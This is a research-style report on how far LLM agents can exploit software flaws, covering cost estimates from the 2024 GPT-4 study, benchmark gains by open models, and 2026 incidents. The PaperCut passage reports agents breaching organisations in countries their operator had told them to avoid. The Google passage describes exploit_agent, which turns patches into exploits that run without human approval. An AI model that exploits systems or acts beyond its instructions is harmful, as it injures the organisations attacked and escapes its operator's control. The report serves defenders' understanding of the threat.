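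It is also unclear whether the ability was specific to hacking. Fang and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 and the open models seemed much worse at using tools, which would hurt their performance on any long task. Models can also fail because they refuse to try. When Zhu and colleagues put two newer open models into their team of agents, neither exploited anything, but one of them, Llama 3.1, refused in 31% of cases. The 2024 results show that GPT-4 was well ahead of nine other models in one particular agent, but they cannot establish that its ability was emergent.

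### Open models since 2024

Eight of the nine models that scored zero in 2024 were open. Open models have since gained the ability, though the best closed models remain ahead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of cyber ability and found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, a later model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

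Progress on ExploitGym was fast. In the original ExploitGym paper, GLM-5.1 succeeded on 4 of 898 tasks. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, published later in 2026, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 105 of 869 tasks in two hours and 130 in six. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 216 and 293, respectively. The comparison with the original paper is approximate because Z.ai used fewer tasks and adjusted the time limits for each model's speed.

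The same model card gives a result for a condition close to the one the 2024 study did not test. In *CyberGym*, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, an agent must trigger a flaw given only its text description and the program's code. The best agents succeeded about 20% of the time in the benchmark's first tests. GLM-5.3 reached 84.5% on its first attempt at each task, without web tools. Triggering a flaw is not the same as exploiting it, but *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 could also turn published fixes into working exploits before users received the update.

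Z.ai also calls this ability "emergent", but means something different from Wei and colleagues. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, not a larger one, and all of its gains came from further training. During that training, its cyber ability grew faster than the company had expected, and its score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

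## The cost estimates and what they imply for attackers

Fang and colleagues estimated that their GPT-4 agent cost $8.80 per exploit, against $25 for a human expert, which made it 2.8 times cheaper. They presented the human figures as rough estimates, meant only to show a trend. The calculation runs as follows:

1. An average run used 347,000 input tokens at $10 per million and 1,700 output tokens at $30 per million. That comes to $3.47 + $0.05 = $3.52.
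2. With 40% of runs succeeding, each success took 2.5 runs on average, and $3.52 ÷ 0.4 = $8.80.
3. An expert who earns $50 an hour and needs 30 minutes per vulnerability costs $25.
4. $25 ÷ $8.80 = 2.8.

Input tokens accounted for almost all of the cost because the agent's tools often returned full web pages or long terminal logs, which the model then had to process.

### The human half hour

The agent's costs come from token counts, but the human time is an assumption. Fang and colleagues don't report timing anyone on the 15 vulnerabilities. For the human estimates, they cite their February experiment with practice websites. There they calculated the $50 hourly rate from a salary of $100,000 a year, but the half-hour estimate doesn't appear. Instead, after carrying out several of the attacks themselves, they estimated that checking a website for one vulnerability takes about 20 minutes.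 At 20 minutes, the expert would cost $16.67, and the agent would be only 1.9 times cheaper.

The agent loses its cost advantage if the expert needs less than about 10.6 minutes, or if fewer than 14% of the agent's runs succeed. An expert with a public exploit to copy could well be that quick, and Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities. Building an exploit from scratch can take far longer. The group typically spent 5 to 24 hours on each CVE-Bench vulnerability, which would cost $250 to $1,200 at the same hourly rate, though those hours included set-up. The true ratio could be much higher or lower than 2.8.

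### Paying for every run

The $8.80 figure is the cost per successful run, but an attacker gains little from exploiting the same vulnerability twice, so the cost per vulnerability matters more. All 75 runs together cost about $264, and the 30 successful ones covered only 13 vulnerabilities. That is about $20 per vulnerability, which removes most of the agent's cost advantage over a $25 human expert.

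An attacker would not have to pay for all 75 runs if software could recognise the first success on each vulnerability and stop. If the 13 exploited vulnerabilities were about equally hard, the cost would fall to roughly $10 each, including the ten failed runs on Iris and Hertzbeat.

Without the CVE descriptions, the saving probably disappears. The agent exploited one vulnerability in that test, so between one and five of its 75 runs succeeded. At $3.52 a run, each success cost between $53 and $264. A human expert would also need more than half an hour without a description, but the 2.8 figure applies only to vulnerabilities that have already been found and described.

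The estimate also leaves out the cost of building the agent, finding vulnerable systems and avoiding detection. A human attacker would bear some of these costs too. In February the group acknowledged that a full analysis would require knowing how criminal hacking organisations work internally, which was beyond their paper's scope.

The group made similar estimates for its other two agents. The last row of the table is for HPTSA, the team of agents. Its cost per run can be calculated from the other figures.

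| Task | Cost per run | Runs that succeeded | Cost per success | Human estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice websites | $4.19 | 42.7% | $9.81 | about $80 | 8 |
| One-day vulnerabilities, with descriptions | $3.52 | 40% | $8.80 | $25 | 2.8 |
| Vulnerabilities not described to the agents | about $4.40 | 18% | $24.40 | $75 | 3.1 |

The ratios depend heavily on how the researchers defined the human's job. The practice websites have the largest ratio because they assumed an analyst would make five attempts of 20 minutes each. A single attempt would have cost about $17, less than twice the agent's $9.81. That agent's cost per run was an average over only five runs.

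### What an exploit cost in 2026

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan gives costs from a January 2026 experiment. Heelan asked agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The agents had no public exploit to copy. They were tested in six scenarios with different goals and combinations of modern defences. GPT-5.2 solved all six, Opus 4.5 solved four, and together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits.

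Most of the successes took less than an hour. Heelan allowed 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. For the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 used 50 million tokens over just more than three hours, which cost about $50. Heelan had four agents working on it in parallel, so the true cost was closer to $150. At the $50 hourly rate from 2024, that would pay an expert for three hours.

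Token prices fell, as Fang and colleagues had expected. They paid about $10 per million tokens, input and output combined, while Heelan paid about $1. At the newer price, an average run from the 2024 study would cost 35 cents and each successful exploit would cost less than a dollar, assuming the same number of tokens and the same success rate. But Heelan's runs could use about 86 times as many tokens. Lower prices made it affordable to attempt much harder exploits, which cost more than the easier ones had in 2024.

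Heelan's flaw was a zero-day, so the costs don't carry over directly to one-day vulnerabilities. Heelan also points out that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS. An exploit for one of those engines could cost far more.

### Do agents scale trivially?

Fang and colleagues called LLM agents "trivially scalable, in contrast to human labor". This is true in the sense that anyone with the money can run a thousand copies of an agent, whereas hiring a thousand experts is hard. Heelan expects that a group's ability to hack will come to be limited by the number of tokens it can process rather than the number of hackers it employs.

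Heelan thinks this will happen first with tasks that an agent can practise offline and whose results a program can check. Exploit development meets both conditions, because the agent can attack its own copy of the software repeatedly and a test shows whether the exploit works. Breaking into a live network and moving around in it is different, because one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the operation, and extra tokens can't undo that mistake. Heelan regarded the QuickJS experiment as weaker evidence about this kind of work.

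A campaign in the late summer of 2026 involved both kinds of task. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to study attackers, reported in *Agents Gone Wild* that a probably Russian-speaking attacker used AI to develop exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. The attacker first built a private copy of a vulnerable network and tested the exploits there, while a parallel process compiled lists of targets from an internet scanning service.

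Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* that the attacker went from an empty workspace to running commands on a real victim's server in under four hours. Agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek then carried out most of the attack. They compromised at least 440 servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries, including 11 organisations within 26 seconds.

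The agents were less successful at going further into the victims' networks. They collected login details from 280 victims but gained administrator control of the whole network at only 12 organisations, or 3%. This fits Heelan's distinction, although the agents may not have tried equally hard everywhere. The agents were also difficult to control. They broke into organisations in several of the 28 countries the attacker had told them to avoid, including Russia and China.

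The campaign also shows why the saving of $16.20 per exploit matters so little. An attacker pays to develop an exploit once and can then use it on every unpatched system within reach. Across 395 organisations, the saving is about four cents each. Speed and the ability to develop an exploit at all matter more. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), the computer scientist Craig Costello argues that AI lowers the cost of work that smaller criminal groups might previously have needed a specialist to do. Such a group may have had no access to an expert at $25 per exploit.

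### Attackers who start from the patch

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompting to autonomous systems of several agents. Its main example was a program called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on an exposed server belonging to an attacker. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, summarises how it worked:

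1. It watched for new patches to popular web applications.
2. It used several language models to compare the code before and after each patch, looking for the flaw that the patch fixed.
3. It drafted an exploit for the likely flaw.
4. It ran the exploit automatically, without asking a person for approval.

Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst in the Google group, told Information Age that this was the first case the group had identified of an attacker using language models to automate the whole sequence, from finding the flaw to breaking into organisations.

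The server also held data taken from victims, and its records suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is less clear how many of the break-ins the agent carried out, because the server also contained conventional attack scripts, including password-guessing tools.

This is close to what the 2024 study warned about, except that exploit_agent started from the patch itself, like the models in Anthropic's tests, and so had much less code to search. Google's researchers think this may be why attackers find it more efficient to use language models on known flaws than to hunt for zero-days. The 2024 study's results had also suggested that known flaws are easier targets, since GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7% without the CVE descriptions.

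Google also saw attackers use agents for parts of an intrusion. One attacker used a multi-agent program called CAIRN during an attack on the American aerospace sector. Another adapted PentAGI, an openly available tool for penetration testing, to scan organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. Riley adds that agents running without restraint leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

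### From disclosure to attack

Attackers can now exploit some flaws within hours of disclosure. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that in 2026 attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, after 20 hours, and one in a program called Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Speed alone doesn't prove that they used AI. The link to AI is clearer for PaperCut. According to Riley, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of the two flaws' disclosure, and the mass campaign began four days after disclosure. Other attackers had already exploited the flaws as zero-days in late August.

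Exploitation has also become more common. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 newly disclosed vulnerabilities exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Per month, that is an increase of about two thirds. Google attributed it mainly to attackers quickly turning known high-risk flaws into exploits, rather than to a surge in zero-days. However, monthly disclosures doubled over the same eight months, from 5,045 to 10,740. Attackers had more flaws to choose from, so they might have exploited more even without becoming faster.

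Defenders are much slower. Flaws that attackers are known to exploit take a median of 87 days to patch, according to a study by the financial-analysis company Moody's, described in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). An organisation that takes three months to patch was already exposed when exploits took weeks to develop, so the main change for it is that attackers can now exploit more flaws and reach more targets. Faster exploit development hurts careful organisations most, because patching within a week used to be a reasonable defence and may now be too slow.

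### What defenders can do

Kang rejected the idea that publishing less about vulnerabilities would protect people, though the gap between 87% and 7% might suggest it. Kang told The Register in April 2024 that security through obscurity was not tenable, and hoped the research would encourage people to install security updates regularly.

The later evidence supports Kang. Exploit_agent worked from the patches, so withholding the CVE descriptions would not have stopped it. Software makers can't hide a patch from attackers while giving it to millions of users, and in open-source projects anyone can read the changed code. Defenders also need the descriptions to decide which of some 10,000 new flaws a month to deal with first. Software makers can do more by shortening the time between publishing a fix in their code and delivering the update. Organisations can install critical updates within days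 or hours and keep vulnerable servers off the public internet until then, as PaperCut's maker urged its customers to do.

Fang and colleagues also asked the security community to consider using LLM agents for defence. Defenders have some advantages, since they can run an agent against a copy of their own system without worrying about detection, and they don't have to search the internet for targets. Software makers can use agents to look for flaws before attackers do. Heelan's own agent found the QuickJS flaw, and OpenAI reported that its bug-finding project, Aardvark, found more and better bugs when it used more tokens. But each flaw found this way needs a patch, and once the patch is public, every organisation that runs the software has to install it before an attacker's agent can work out what it fixed.
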